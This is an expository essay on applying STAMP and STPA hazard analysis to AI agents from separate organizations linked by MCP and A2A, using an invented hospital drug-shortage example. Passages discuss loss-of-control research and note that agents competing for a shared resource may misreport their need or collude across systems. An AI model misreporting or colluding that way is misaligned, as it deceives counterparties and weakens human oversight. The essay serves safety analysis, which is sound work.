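# Safety control structures for AI agents from different organizations with no common designer

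## Safety control structures and the protocols AI agents use

A safety control structure is the arrangement of controllers, control actions and feedback channels that keeps a system within safe limits. The term comes from STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of accidents that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). In STAMP, accidents happen when safety constraints, the necessary limits on a system's behavior, are not enforced. A broken part is only one possible reason for this. Engineers typically apply the theory to systems designed as a whole, such as aircraft and power plants.

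AI agents increasingly form systems that nobody designs or governs as a whole. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the outcome and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Open protocols give companies a common format, so one company's agent can use another company's tools or hand work to that company's agent. Because each company designs only its own part, this raises the question of who could set safety constraints for the whole system and how anyone could enforce them. "Control" here means keeping a process within limits, as it does in engineering.

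### Accidents as failures of control

Older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into components, estimate how often each one fails and combine the estimates. In a handbook for practitioners, Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain that this procedure assumes that components operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do in the whole system and have no feedback loops between them, and that analysts can study their interactions pair by pair. Electromechanical machines came close enough to meeting these conditions, but systems that contain a lot of software often do not.

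The handbook gives an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A local rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as cars do on a ferry. The devices disabled the cars, so nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. No component had failed, but neither the rental company nor the ferry operator had designed the combination of their systems.

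Safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact and can't be seen by inspecting any single part. Leveson and Thomas conclude that keeping a system safe means controlling both the components and their interactions. In their airspace example, if every airline chose its own routes and times, too many aircraft would try to land at Heathrow or Chicago at five in the afternoon. Air traffic control keeps aircraft apart and traffic moving, though this sometimes means a worse route for a particular flight.

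The same example contains the basic unit of STAMP, the control loop. An air traffic controller (the controller) gives instructions to turn, climb or descend (control actions) to the aircraft in a sector (the controlled process). Radar and radio replies supply feedback. The controller uses this feedback to build a picture of where each aircraft is and where it is heading. STAMP calls this picture the process model, and the controller uses it to choose the next instruction. The loop enforces the safety constraint that aircraft keep a minimum distance from one another.

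A controller's process model can be wrong even when every part of the control loop works. The Mars Polar Lander's software was designed to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered a touchdown, but unfolding the legs also produced signals in those sensors. Engineers expected this noise, but the software requirements did not include it. The software treated these signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface. More reliable sensors or engines would not have prevented this.

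Control loops can form a hierarchy. A pilot controls an aircraft, an air traffic controller constrains the pilot, the controller's employer sets procedures and staffing, and a regulator sets rules for the employer. Each level's controlled process is the level below it, which receives constraints and sends back reports. Leveson and Thomas interpret control broadly at every level, including interlocks, redundant parts, maintenance procedures, government regulation, insurance, the courts and even self-interest. Under this interpretation, agents from different companies can be subject to constraints that no central operator enforces.

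### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method that Leveson and her colleagues built on STAMP. It starts from what people want to avoid and works down to causes.

In the first step, the analysts decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas advise them to include the parts over which the designers have some control. A nuclear plant's designers can prevent a release of radioactive material but can't control the wind, so the wind is outside the system. The analysts then name the losses that stakeholders refuse to accept, such as death or injury. Next they name the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, so the hazard "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes the constraint "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation".

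The second step is to draw the control structure, with its controllers, actions and feedback. In the third, the analysts take each control action and look for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. STPA recognizes four kinds of unsafe control action, and an instruction to change altitude can serve for all of them:

- The controller does not give an instruction that safety requires. Two aircraft converge at the same altitude and neither crew receives an order to climb.
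- The controller gives an instruction that creates the hazard, such as a descent through an altitude that another aircraft occupies.
- The instruction is right but comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action goes on too long or stops too soon, as when a crew ends a climb before reaching the altitude that would separate it from other traffic.

In the fourth step, the analysts ask why each of these might happen. Feedback may be missing or false, the process model may be out of date, or the requirements may be incomplete. The analysts also look for cases where the controller gives a safe instruction and nobody carries it out, perhaps because the crew missed the radio call. The resulting scenarios lead to new requirements, design changes and tests.

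Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios those methods found and many more, often involving software. They developed STPA themselves, and for details they cite presentations at MIT's workshops on STAMP. The ferry and the lander are better reasons to take the approach seriously, because an analyst looking for broken parts would have found none in either case.

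### A tool call through MCP

The first of the two protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), gives agents a standard way to find and call tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and the current specification is dated 28 July 2026. As an example, *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a hypothetical restaurant where a manager agent has to order an ingredient urgently but first needs to know what is in stock.

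Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three pieces of software: a host, a client and a server. The host is the application that contains the agent, here the restaurant's own application. It creates a separate client for each server it connects to, and each client communicates only with its own server. The server provides the tools. It may run on the restaurant's own machine, or a software vendor may run it elsewhere, in which case every call crosses from one organization to another.

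The exchange usually begins when the client requests a list of tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal template for the inputs the tool accepts. The reply may also include a schema for the output and annotations about the tool's behavior. The host passes the descriptions to the language model, which selects a tool by matching them against the task. The client then sends a call containing the tool's name, the arguments (for instance, the ingredient to look up), the protocol version, and the client's identity and capabilities.

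The server runs the tool and returns text, an image or structured data, with a flag that marks any error. The specification separates malformed requests from errors within the tool, such as a date in the past, because a language model can often correct errors of the second kind and try again. If the server needs more input, such as the user's confirmation, it returns a request for it, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The host then passes the result to the model, which plans its next step.

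The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed the sessions that earlier versions opened between client and server. Each request is now self-contained, and any copy of the server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that has to keep track of something, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier for it, which the language model has to supply in the next call. Removing sessions makes servers easier to run at scale, but it also makes the continuity of a transaction depend partly on the model reproducing the identifier correctly.

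In an MCP exchange, the host keeps the full conversation history and enforces the security boundaries between servers. No server receives the whole conversation or can see into another server. The host is therefore the only place where anyone can see everything an agent has done with its tools. It belongs to the deploying organization, which runs the agent and is responsible for it. The architecture includes no channel between different organizations' hosts, even when they call the same server.

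The specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It only recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and it prescribes no particular way for users to interact with tools. A server may change its list of tools and should then notify subscribed clients. Clients may cache the list for a period the server sets, which is five minutes in the specification's example. During that time, an agent may rely on a tool description that is no longer accurate, which in STAMP's terms is an outdated process model.

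### A delegated task through A2A

After finding that stocks are low, the restaurant's agent contacts a supplier. A tool call is a poor fit here because the supplier may need to check several warehouses, propose a substitute and wait for an answer. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one independent agent delegate this kind of task to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes the version that the protocol's maintainers froze on 12 March 2026. In August 2026, A2A joined MCP under the Agentic AI Foundation.

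The restaurant's agent first needs the supplier's agent card, a file that the supplier publishes at a fixed location on its web domain. The card identifies the agent and the organization providing it, lists the agent's skills with examples, and specifies which connections and protocol versions the agent accepts and how a client must authenticate. The restaurant can also get cards from a catalog or enter their locations by hand, since A2A prescribes no single global registry, as Jones and Blount note. They call the card a contract for starting an interaction, though only the supplier writes it. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered the card since its publication, but not that the supplier has the skills it lists.

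The restaurant's agent then sends a message, such as a plain-text request for a price and a delivery time. The agent can attach files, structured data, or identifiers that link the message to an earlier conversation or an existing task. The supplier's agent may reply directly to a simple request. Otherwise it creates a task with an identifier, a history and a state.

Ghumare lists nine task states, one of them a technical placeholder. A task begins as submitted and then becomes working. It can pause because the remote agent needs authorization or further input, for example when the supplier has run out of an ingredient and offers a substitute. It ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The client can follow these changes by asking at intervals, keeping a connection open for updates or giving the supplier's agent an address for notices. By default, the client's request returns only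 when the task has paused or ended, so the developer gets no report while the work is under way. The result, here a quotation, arrives as an artifact attached to the task. Extensions add rules for particular trades. One, for example, carries proof that the restaurant authorized a payment.

The client does not learn anything else about the other agent, including which model it uses, what tools or memory it has, or how it plans to do the job. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this principle "opaque execution". It suits companies that want to protect their data and methods, but it also means that the supplier's agent may call further tools, or delegate part of the order to a third company, without the restaurant knowing.

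Both exchanges fit the shape of a control loop:

| Element | Air traffic control | MCP tool call | A2A task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Air traffic controller | Host and its language model | Client agent |
| Control action | Instruction to a crew | Call with arguments | Message, or request to cancel |
| Controlled process | Aircraft in the sector | Whatever the tool reads or changes | The remote agent's work |
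| Feedback | Radar and radio replies | Result or error | Task states and artifacts |
| Process model | Picture of positions and headings | Tool descriptions and earlier results | Agent card, task state and earlier messages |

The fit is looser in the last column. An air traffic controller can check a pilot's report against radar, whereas in A2A the agent doing a task also reports its state. That agent also has its own principal, the organization it acts for, and may reject the task. MCP and A2A standardize the messages but don't provide a controller above both organizations, as air traffic control is above two airlines.

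### How much agents use these protocols

Tool use through MCP has grown quickly. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. In January 2025 there were about 4,900 such tools. Monthly downloads of the servers rose from 80,000 to 14 million over roughly the same period.

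Stein also sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyze it, and action tools, which alter something outside the agent by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Action tools rose from 27 percent of downloads to 65 percent over the period. In control-loop terms, agents at first used MCP mostly to obtain feedback and now use it mostly to issue control actions. Software development accounts for 90 percent of server downloads, and most action tools serve work of moderate consequence. Finance is an exception, and the number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

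AI also helps write the servers. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026. Stein counted a server if it had even one such sign, such as a change that credited a coding agent as co-author. The figure therefore includes servers written mostly by people and misses AI-assisted ones without such traces. The trend is steep either way, and Stein warns that tool creation may outpace human oversight once coding agents routinely build tools for other agents.

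These numbers have a known bias because they count installations rather than use. A company may install a server once and call it a million times or never. The data also leave out private tools and many servers that vendors host remotely, which would carry much of the traffic between organizations. Later counts show a similar trend but still do not measure use. The MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported fourfold growth since the start of the year, but these counts do not show what people build with the kits. For A2A, Ghumare cites support from more than 150 organizations, which is little evidence of how many tasks pass between them.

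### How often agents of different organizations meet

There is little direct evidence on that point, but it suggests that such meetings are still uncommon. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, consulted companies in mid-2026 for a report to the Australian government. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes what the institute heard from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and suppliers of agents. Most agents fell into two groups. Some worked inside a company, writing code or doing research whose output an employee or a program could check. Others dealt with customers under strict guardrails, extracting data from documents or answering questions from a fixed handbook.

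Deliberately connected systems of agents were rare. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen a company use explicit protocols to link agents across several of its own business functions, let alone with agents at other companies. When a customer-facing system contained several agents, one typically passed the whole case to the next, and often only one was active at a time. The consultations were small (the acknowledgements name ten people), and Reid and colleagues present them as a snapshot of a fast-moving market. Still, they suggest that the economy was not yet full of negotiating agents.

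The report sorts deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common. Under singular governance, one organization governs every agent and can change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organizations deploy agents into a shared environment and accept its rules, which are either agreed among them or set by a party such as a marketplace. Each organization governs only its own agents, and the shared rules cover interactions between agents from different organizations. An open environment has no central governing body and no binding shared rules. An agent may have no reliable information about its counterparty (the agent or organization it is dealing with), and Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as potentially hostile.

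A company with singular governance can apply STAMP much as an aircraft maker does, even if the engineering is difficult. The lack of a common designer becomes a problem in federations and open environments. Agents already operate in both, though many of them still deal with humans on the other side. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's human suppliers, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates with carriers who are mostly people. Automation on both sides is further along where the interaction is narrow. On Amazon's marketplace, for example, retailers' pricing systems respond to one another's prices many times a day. In open environments, some agents already act for consumers. In January 2026, Mastercard began letting some Australian cardholders authorize an agent to complete purchases, and consumers use general-purpose agents such as the open-source OpenClaw to deal with airlines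 and customer-service systems.

Reid and colleagues hold that an organization enters a tier through its own decisions about deployment, but their remarks on customer service suggest that its customers' decisions can also play a part. A company may build an agent to answer human customers and reasonably regard it as a system under its sole governance. If a customer then sends an agent to make the inquiry, the company's agent is dealing with one that the company does not govern and whose principal has agreed to little or nothing, even though the company has changed nothing and may not notice.

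## What is lost when nobody designs the whole

In this invented example, two hospitals need a drug that is in short supply. Each has an ordering agent that buys over A2A from a distributor's agent. The distributor stores the drug with a fourth organization, a warehouse company, which holds 100 vials. All three agents read stock levels over MCP from the warehouse company's tool server. The loss to avoid is a patient going without the drug. The system constraint is that the number of vials promised never exceeds the number in stock.

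The constraint can fail if the distributor's agent promises more vials than it has. Suppose Hospital A and Hospital B each order 60 vials. The agent handles the orders as separate tasks and reads a stock level of 100 both times, because the published level falls only when vials leave the building. It accepts both orders and has now promised 120 vials. A careful distributor would prevent this by keeping a running total of its promises. But a patient can go without the drug in other ways, and most of them involve more than one organization.

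STPA is a method for finding them. In an aircraft project, each of its steps relies on somebody's authority to decide which losses count, draw the whole control structure, make a named party responsible for each constraint, look inside every part for causes, or order a change. Nobody can do any of this for all four organizations in the example.

### Naming the losses

Leveson holds that a system's hazards are the ones its stakeholders agree to avoid, and that no set is right or wrong. Sometimes an outside body chooses the set. The US Department of Defense, for instance, requires producers of nuclear weapons to consider four hazards, including an accident that produces a nuclear yield. For most systems, the developer and its customers choose.

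Each organization in the example would write a different list. The distributor might name unpaid invoices and expired stock, the warehouse company might name a data breach, and each hospital might name harm to its own patients. Hospital A's list would not include harm to Hospital B's patients, although a large precautionary order from Hospital A could leave one of them without the drug.

Combining the four lists would not be enough, because analysts can't work out the hazards of a whole system by studying its parts. Leveson gives the example of an automatic door. In a building, the door should open whenever someone asks, so that people can escape a fire, but on a train it must stay shut between stations. Someone who examined only the door could not tell which constraint applied. The distributor's agent poses the same problem, because its supplier may have sold the same software to a stationery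 wholesaler, whose late deliveries harm nobody.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) lists missing safety constraints among the ways people can lose control of AI systems. It describes how several parties may all see the need for a constraint while none feels responsible for setting it. It also cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, to suggest that there may be no fair way to merge the parties' preferences. But the theorem concerns full rankings of three or more options, and agreeing that no patient should go without a drug is a much easier problem. The four organizations' difficulty is that nobody has called a meeting to discuss it.

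People at a meeting would also have to improve the constraint, because a distributor could satisfy it by promising nothing. Leveson notes that in most technical systems doing nothing is usually safe; a missile that stays on the ground harms nobody. With medicines, both supplying the drug and withholding it carry risks. The example therefore needs a second constraint, that available vials reach the patients who need them, and someone has to decide what happens when the two constraints conflict.

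### Drawing the control structure

Each organization can diagram its own agent, staff and tools. Hospital A can also draw an arrow to the distributor's agent, but it does not know how the distributor's side works, such as whether a person approves large promises. It may not know that Hospital B is also a customer. The structure can also change without anyone deciding to change it, because any hospital that finds the distributor's agent card can place an order and make the existing diagram out of date.

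Outsiders can partly reconstruct a control structure from public documents. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, did this for a generic AI developer that uses coding agents internally, drawing on published safety frameworks, laws and similar material. Their first pass recorded about 50 points where the structure was incomplete or inconsistent. Four control actions had no named controller, including the authority to pause or restrict agents. The documents named one controller that could expand the agents' deployment but none that could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues treat what the documents leave open as something the developer should disclose. They do not conclude that these controllers are missing in practice.

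An outsider could draw the hospital example in the same way, using agent cards, protocol specifications and terms of sale. But Carlucci and colleagues drew their boundary around a single developer, who can be asked about every gap they found. In the hospital example, neither the distributor nor the warehouse company has to answer for a gap that lies between them.

### Assigning responsibility

Leveson explains that in a designed system, someone assigns each safety requirement to a part of the control structure, together with the authority to carry it out, accountability for the result and the necessary feedback.

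Without such an assignment, each organization in the example can make a reasonable assumption about the others, with the result that nobody reserves the vials. The distributor assumes the published stock level counts only vials that are free to sell. The warehouse company publishes what is on its shelves and expects sellers to keep track of what they have promised. The hospitals assume a completed A2A task means that someone has set their vials aside.

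Leveson's *Safety-III* describes a real case in which one hospital failed to give a medication that was required before a new type of surgery. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and nobody told her that this surgery was different. The usual handoff between doctor and nurse did not mention the medication, and the electronic health record did not show who was responsible for it, so everyone thought someone else was giving it. The same thing happened three times before an investigation with systems-theoretic methods identified these causes. The hospital had managers who could rewrite the handoff procedure, but AI agents from different organizations may have no one with that authority over all of them.

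Overlapping responsibility can be as dangerous as missing responsibility. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after an onboard collision-avoidance system and a ground controller gave the pilots conflicting instructions. Leveson recommends resolving such conflicts at a higher level and passing the answer down as a constraint, perhaps a rule about which instruction pilots must follow. If the distributor's promise conflicts with the warehouse's stock level, Hospital A's agent has no higher level to set a rule about which one to rely on.

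### Finding unsafe actions and their causes

The distributor's central control action is to promise vials. It can be unsafe in all four of the ways STPA recognizes:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Who holds the deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent declines Hospital B's order while unsold vials remain and a patient is waiting | Hospital B |
| Given, and creates a hazard | The agent promises 60 vials to each hospital | The distributor and the warehouse company |
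| Given too late | The agent confirms Hospital B's order after the patient's treatment should have begun | Hospital B |
| Kept up too long | The agent holds vials for operations that Hospital A has canceled | Hospital A |

Only the case in the second row breaks the constraint on promised units. The distributor's analysts could think of the other three cases, but they could not tell from their own records when any of them was happening.

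In the last step of STPA, analysts look for causes. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), a set of teaching slides, gives them sentence openings to complete, such as "Controller incorrectly believes X because". Here the false belief could be about how much of the drug Hospital A has secured, and it can arise even when every agent works as specified.

Suppose Hospital A's pharmacy orders the drug in boxes of five vials. Its agent sends an order for 18, meaning boxes. The distributor's agent counts in vials and promises 18. The order passes every automatic check because the quantity field requires only a whole number. Hospital A now expects 90 vials and stops looking for other suppliers, but it will receive 18.

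Hospital B then orders 80 vials and says so clearly. The distributor counts 98 vials promised from a stock of 100, which is within the constraint, but the hospitals count 170. The agents can't settle whether the constraint holds until someone defines "unit" for all of them.

Reid and colleagues call mismatches like the one between boxes and vials semantic divergence. They explain that a shared message format does not remove it, because two organizations can attach different meanings to the same field, such as "deadline" or "authorised". The failure is silent because each agent continues with its own interpretation. How often this happens is unknown, since few organizations publish data on their agents' failures.

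The records would not help much either. Hospital A's log and the distributor's both show an order for 18 and a confirmation of 18, so an investigator who compared them would find no discrepancy. To find the cause, someone would have to compare the hospital's purchasing catalog with the distributor's, and no one has access to both.

### Feedback from a counterparty

The organizations could close several of these gaps by agreeing on a list of losses and on who is responsible for each constraint. Feedback is harder to restore, because companies have reasons to keep their agents' workings private and A2A's principle of opaque execution lets them do so.

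A controller needs two kinds of feedback to keep promises within stock and direct the drug to the right patients. The first is about the physical process, which here means how many vials there are. The warehouse company's server reports this independently of the distributor, much as radar lets an air traffic controller check what pilots report. The second is about the other controllers' process models, such as what Hospital A's agent means by 18 or how many vials the distributor's agent counts as already promised. No instrument in the example measures this, and the task state "completed" looks the same whether or not the two agents agree on what was ordered.

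A2A messages can carry any text, so Hospital A's agent could ask "Is that 18 vials?", and a sensible developer would have it do so. Asking works for an honest misunderstanding that someone has foreseen, but less well when interests diverge. If the distributor's agent asks each hospital how many patients are waiting, the hospital that gives the higher number may get more of the drug. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent competing for a shared resource can misreport its need. The distributor can't inspect the wards, so it relies on the hospitals to report their need, even though they can gain by exaggerating it.

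Companies have always dealt with people whose thoughts they can't read, but human trade also relies on unwritten assumptions. A sales clerk who knows that Hospital A usually takes 90 vials might call to check an order for 18. According to Reid and colleagues, AI systems are prone to interpret tasks in ways a human employee never would, especially when the instructions leave something implicit. The distributor can also replace the language model behind its agent without telling the hospitals, which makes past dealings a weaker guide to what the agent will do next.

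In *Safety-III*, Leveson draws on the work of safety researcher Jens Rasmussen to set out three conditions that a controller, whether a person or software, must meet to respond to a hazard. The controller must be able to learn that the hazardous state exists, have accurate information while there is still time to prevent the loss, and have some means of intervening.

Hospital A's agent meets none of these conditions in the case of the 18 boxes. Nothing signals a problem until a small package arrives, and by then the distributor has promised 80 of the remaining 82 vials to Hospital B. The agent also can't reopen the order. Ghumare notes that in A2A v1.0, trying to cancel a completed task or send it another message returns an error. The agent would have to start a new task and hope that the distributor could still help. Reid and colleagues make the general point that once an action has created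 a commitment between organizations, the organization that took the action can't reverse it alone.

The organizations could agree to exchange more than A2A requires, such as the unit they use or a list of outstanding promises. Even then, each would rely on what its counterparty chose to report.

### Ordering a change

The problem with the 18 boxes is easy to fix, since each order only has to state its unit. Each organization can change its own agent, but separate corrections can cancel each other out. Suppose both sides notice the mismatch and each adopts the other's unit. Hospital A's agent now orders in vials, and the distributor's agent reads orders as boxes. When the hospital next orders 18 vials from a full stock of 100, the distributor sets aside 90 vials and has 10 left for Hospital B.

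Other changes require someone to choose between constraints. In Leveson's example, train doors must open only when the train has stopped at a platform, but passengers must also be able to get out between stations in an emergency. The train's designers can resolve this by adding an exception for emergencies. Similarly, Hospital A needs to rely on the distributor's promise, but a patient at Hospital B may need the same vials more urgently. An emergency exception would require a definition of an emergency and someone to verify each claim, and none of the four organizations can impose either on the other three.

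### Whether STAMP needs a designer

Leveson's own work suggests that STAMP can apply to systems without a common designer, despite these difficulties. *Engineering a Safer World* states that safety control structures in social systems "often are not designed but evolve over time", and that analysts can still examine and redesign them.

Leveson's main example is drug safety in the United States. Congress, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), manufacturers, insurers, scientific journals, doctors and patients all have responsibilities. Most appear to mean well, but each responds to its own incentives, and the combined result does not necessarily serve the public. Leveson draws this structure, lists what each party should do and looks for where practice falls short.

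STAMP can describe how accidents happen even in a system that nobody designed as a whole. The hospital example has controllers, control actions and feedback, and an analyst can identify the constraint that nobody enforced. STPA, however, produces requirements, and a requirement has no effect until somebody with power over the relevant part of the system adopts it. Nobody planned the drug safety structure from the beginning, but some of its members have that power over large parts of it. Congress can change the FDA's duties and funding, and an office within the FDA can remove a drug from the market.

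None of the four organizations has that kind of power over the other three. A legislature might have it if all four operated in its country and it chose to act. Otherwise, each organization can act only on findings about its own part.

Separate analyses could make matters worse. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts, working from the same sources, would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. A single company's managers can choose one version and work from it, but four organizations could each carry out an honest analysis that leaves the meaning of "18" to somebody else. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past disasters for AI, argues that an analysis is valid only within its own frame. The more detailed the analysis is within that frame, the greater the risk that people will mistake passing it for proof that the system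 is safe.

Existing applications of STAMP to AI do not yet fill this gap. Barrett and colleagues examine a human controller supervising a process that contains an AI system, and only while the system is in operation. They say they have not fully addressed systems with multiple AI agents or systems with no single controller. They also leave out regulators and managers above the human controller, additional controllers acting on the same process, inputs from other organizations' AI systems, and collusion between agents in separate systems.

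The hospital example has several of these omissions, which reflect the limited scope of an early study and do not show that the method fails. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas, which Barrett and colleagues cite on this point, already allows for other controllers and for inputs from other processes. But findings about one supervised AI system may not carry over to three agents with different principals. The study by Carlucci and colleagues, which shares an author with this one, also covers only a single developer.

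In *Safety-III*, Leveson takes the stronger position that the entire sociotechnical system must be designed to prevent hazards, even when it is as complex and adaptive as healthcare. She attributes the slow progress in patient safety since 1999 partly to uncoordinated, piecemeal efforts and contrasts that progress with aviation's record. She also cites a 2014 report from the US Department of Health and Human Services, which found that significant improvements had come from changes to the wider healthcare system, such as payment incentives and information sharing.

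This evidence supports coordination more clearly than it supports a single designer. A payer can change how hospitals behave by changing what it pays for, without mapping how every ward works. Aviation also consists of many separate companies, but regulators approve its aircraft and license its pilots. Its safety record therefore shows what coordination can achieve when regulators have that authority, but offers little guidance on what four organizations could achieve without it.

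## View one: someone must be made responsible for the whole

The most direct remedy for the hospital example is to give someone authority over the interactions between the four organizations. The case for this follows closely from STAMP. If safety depends on how the parts interact, four careful organizations can still leave a patient without the drug, with nobody responsible for the interactions between them.

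Engineers in older industries have found the same gap. *The "rise of the machine" and the need for a System-of-Systems safety methodology?* draws on work in energy, rail, defense and aerospace, and lists ownership of risk among the problems of combined systems. It argues that adding up the safety arguments for separate components does not solve these problems.

Leveson makes a similar point about healthcare in *Safety-III*. Most efforts to improve patient safety have concentrated on doctors and nurses, who have only limited control over how a hospital runs. An ordering agent is in much the same position. Its developer can make it more careful, but it still won't have access to the distributor's count of promised vials.

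Overconfidence is another reason to create the role before anything goes wrong. Leveson holds that most major accidents follow from the overconfidence that success brings, because people who see no losses conclude that the risk has fallen when it hasn't. A distributor that has never run short has little reason to ask what the warehouse's stock figure includes, but someone whose job is to look for hazards would ask anyway.

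The role is smaller than a designer's. Whoever held it would not need to write the agents or know which language models they use. For the vials, it would be enough to define the unit, require every promise to reduce a shared count, see that count, and be able to suspend a seller that ignored it. The holder would also have to decide when the list of hazards was good enough to act on, because no deterministic method exists for finding all of a system's hazards (Rae and Alexander, 2011, *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?*).

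### Who holds authority in a system of systems

Engineers call a combination like the hospital example a system of systems. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, proposed two tests for the term. The parts must be able to do useful work on their own, and after the parts join, their owners must still run them at least partly for the owners' own purposes. Size and distance don't matter. An air defense network aboard a single ship can qualify if its parts have independent owners and commanders, while one that covers hundreds of square miles can fail the tests if a single authority buys and commands everything.

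Maier then sorted these systems into three types by who manages them, and later authors added a fourth. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, describes all four. The agent examples in the table are illustrations.

| Type | Who holds authority | Agents that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs the whole for set purposes, and the members normally put those purposes first | Ordering agents of several hospitals with one owner |
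| Acknowledged | The whole has a designated manager and its own resources, but members keep their own goals and funding, and changes need their agreement | Agents of separate hospitals that jointly pay for a purchasing manager |
| Collaborative | Members work together more or less voluntarily, and the leading ones decide whom to serve | Agents of companies that adopt common rules and refuse to deal with anyone who breaks them |
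| Virtual | There is no central manager and no agreed purpose | The three agents in the hospital example |

Maier's example of a collaborative system is the Internet of the 1990s. The Internet Engineering Task Force wrote its standards but had no power to enforce them. The only enforcement came from agreements among the major service providers, which could refuse to carry traffic from sites that misbehaved. His examples of virtual systems are the World Wide Web, which runs on top of the Internet, and national economies.

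The open environments that Reid and colleagues describe are virtual systems in this sense. Their federations are harder to classify because "federation" covers arrangements of very different strength. Reid and colleagues use it for groups whose members have accepted the group's rules. In *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, Sommerville calls a system "federated" if it has a formal governance body but participation is voluntary, and nobody can guarantee when, or whether, members will carry out that body's policies. Sommerville expects members to avoid damaging a system that benefits them all. That may hold for a shared message format, but a shortage gives each hospital a reason to take more than its share.

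People who misjudge the type of system also misjudge what they can demand of its members. Maier explains that the designer of a directed system can, to some extent, require a part to behave in a way that is not to its own advantage. A member of a collaborative system is unlikely to behave that way. An emergency rule that made Hospital A give up vials to Hospital B would therefore need something close to a directed system, or a benefit that made Hospital A willing to join.

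Maier's account of the International Space Station shows that an organization can be responsible for a whole system without having enough power over a part the system needs. NASA was the integrating organization and had considerable authority over the components' specifications. But the station needed one Russian component to stay in orbit, and NASA had limited influence over whether the Russian space agency would deliver it on time, or at all.

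Engineers know least about the types of systems of systems that agents are most likely to form. According to SEBoK, early work concentrated on acknowledged systems, where engineers could adapt their existing methods, and the field has since recognized that most systems of systems are collaborative or virtual. SEBoK also describes systems that people don't notice until something makes them significant. The four organizations might discover only when the drug runs out that they had formed a system.

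### Hazard analysis of trucks, haulers and missiles

Researchers have tried systems-theoretic hazard analysis on several systems of this kind. One is the truck platoon, in which a driver steers the first truck and the others follow closely under automatic control. The trucks can have different owners and makers. Axelsson and Kobetski, in *Towards a Risk Analysis Method for Systems-of-Systems Based on Systems Thinking*, extended STAMP so that the analysis produces requirements for each truck while assuming as little as possible about how the truck works inside.

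One chain of their analysis starts from the loss "platoon occupant gets injured". The hazard is too short a gap between trucks, and the constraint is a gap long enough to avoid collisions. A following truck breaks this constraint if it accelerates when the gap is already at its lower limit, perhaps because its distance sensor is wrong. They therefore require every truck to check its measured distance against a second source and return to manual control if the two disagree.

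A second chain starts from the loss of the fuel saving. The hazard is too long a gap, which can open when the lead truck accelerates faster than a heavier truck behind it. Axelsson and Kobetski suggest putting the trucks with the weakest acceleration in front, or having a truck that can't keep up tell the leader, which then has to ease off. They note that the two hazards, too short a gap and too long a gap, somewhat contradict each other. Somebody has to decide what gap is acceptable, and somebody has to make one owner's truck slow down for another's.

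Their diagram includes organizations that might do this. One sets the standards that let trucks of different brands form a platoon, and another operates a coordinator that helps trucks find each other and restricts platooning when road conditions are poor. Their general model also includes an organization that owns the whole system of systems. The method therefore assumes that someone fills this role, which is missing between AI agents. The study stops at the requirements and does not report that any truck maker or standards body adopted them.

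Axelsson was more critical in *Towards a Unified Approach to System-of-Systems Risk Analysis Based on Systems Theory* (2020), though the paper describes STAMP as a useful basis. STAMP needs a clear description of the system, but independent owners may withhold details for commercial reasons. The analysts then have to guess, or wait until a later stage when they have less influence on the design. STAMP also assumes a fixed control structure, whereas the members of a system of systems come and go. Without tools to handle these changes, analysts may have to repeat the work for each new combination.

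Axelsson proposes several remedies. The designers can add mediating systems to perform control tasks that no member performs, or change the incentives of members that would otherwise put their own goals first. They can also monitor the system in operation. Members would send data to a shared model of the whole, which would raise an alarm when events moved outside the expected range. The owners of the whole would then revise the requirements, and the members would update their software. Axelsson says this loop would have to run much faster than was possible at the time. Someone would also still have to be in charge of the whole to receive the alarm.

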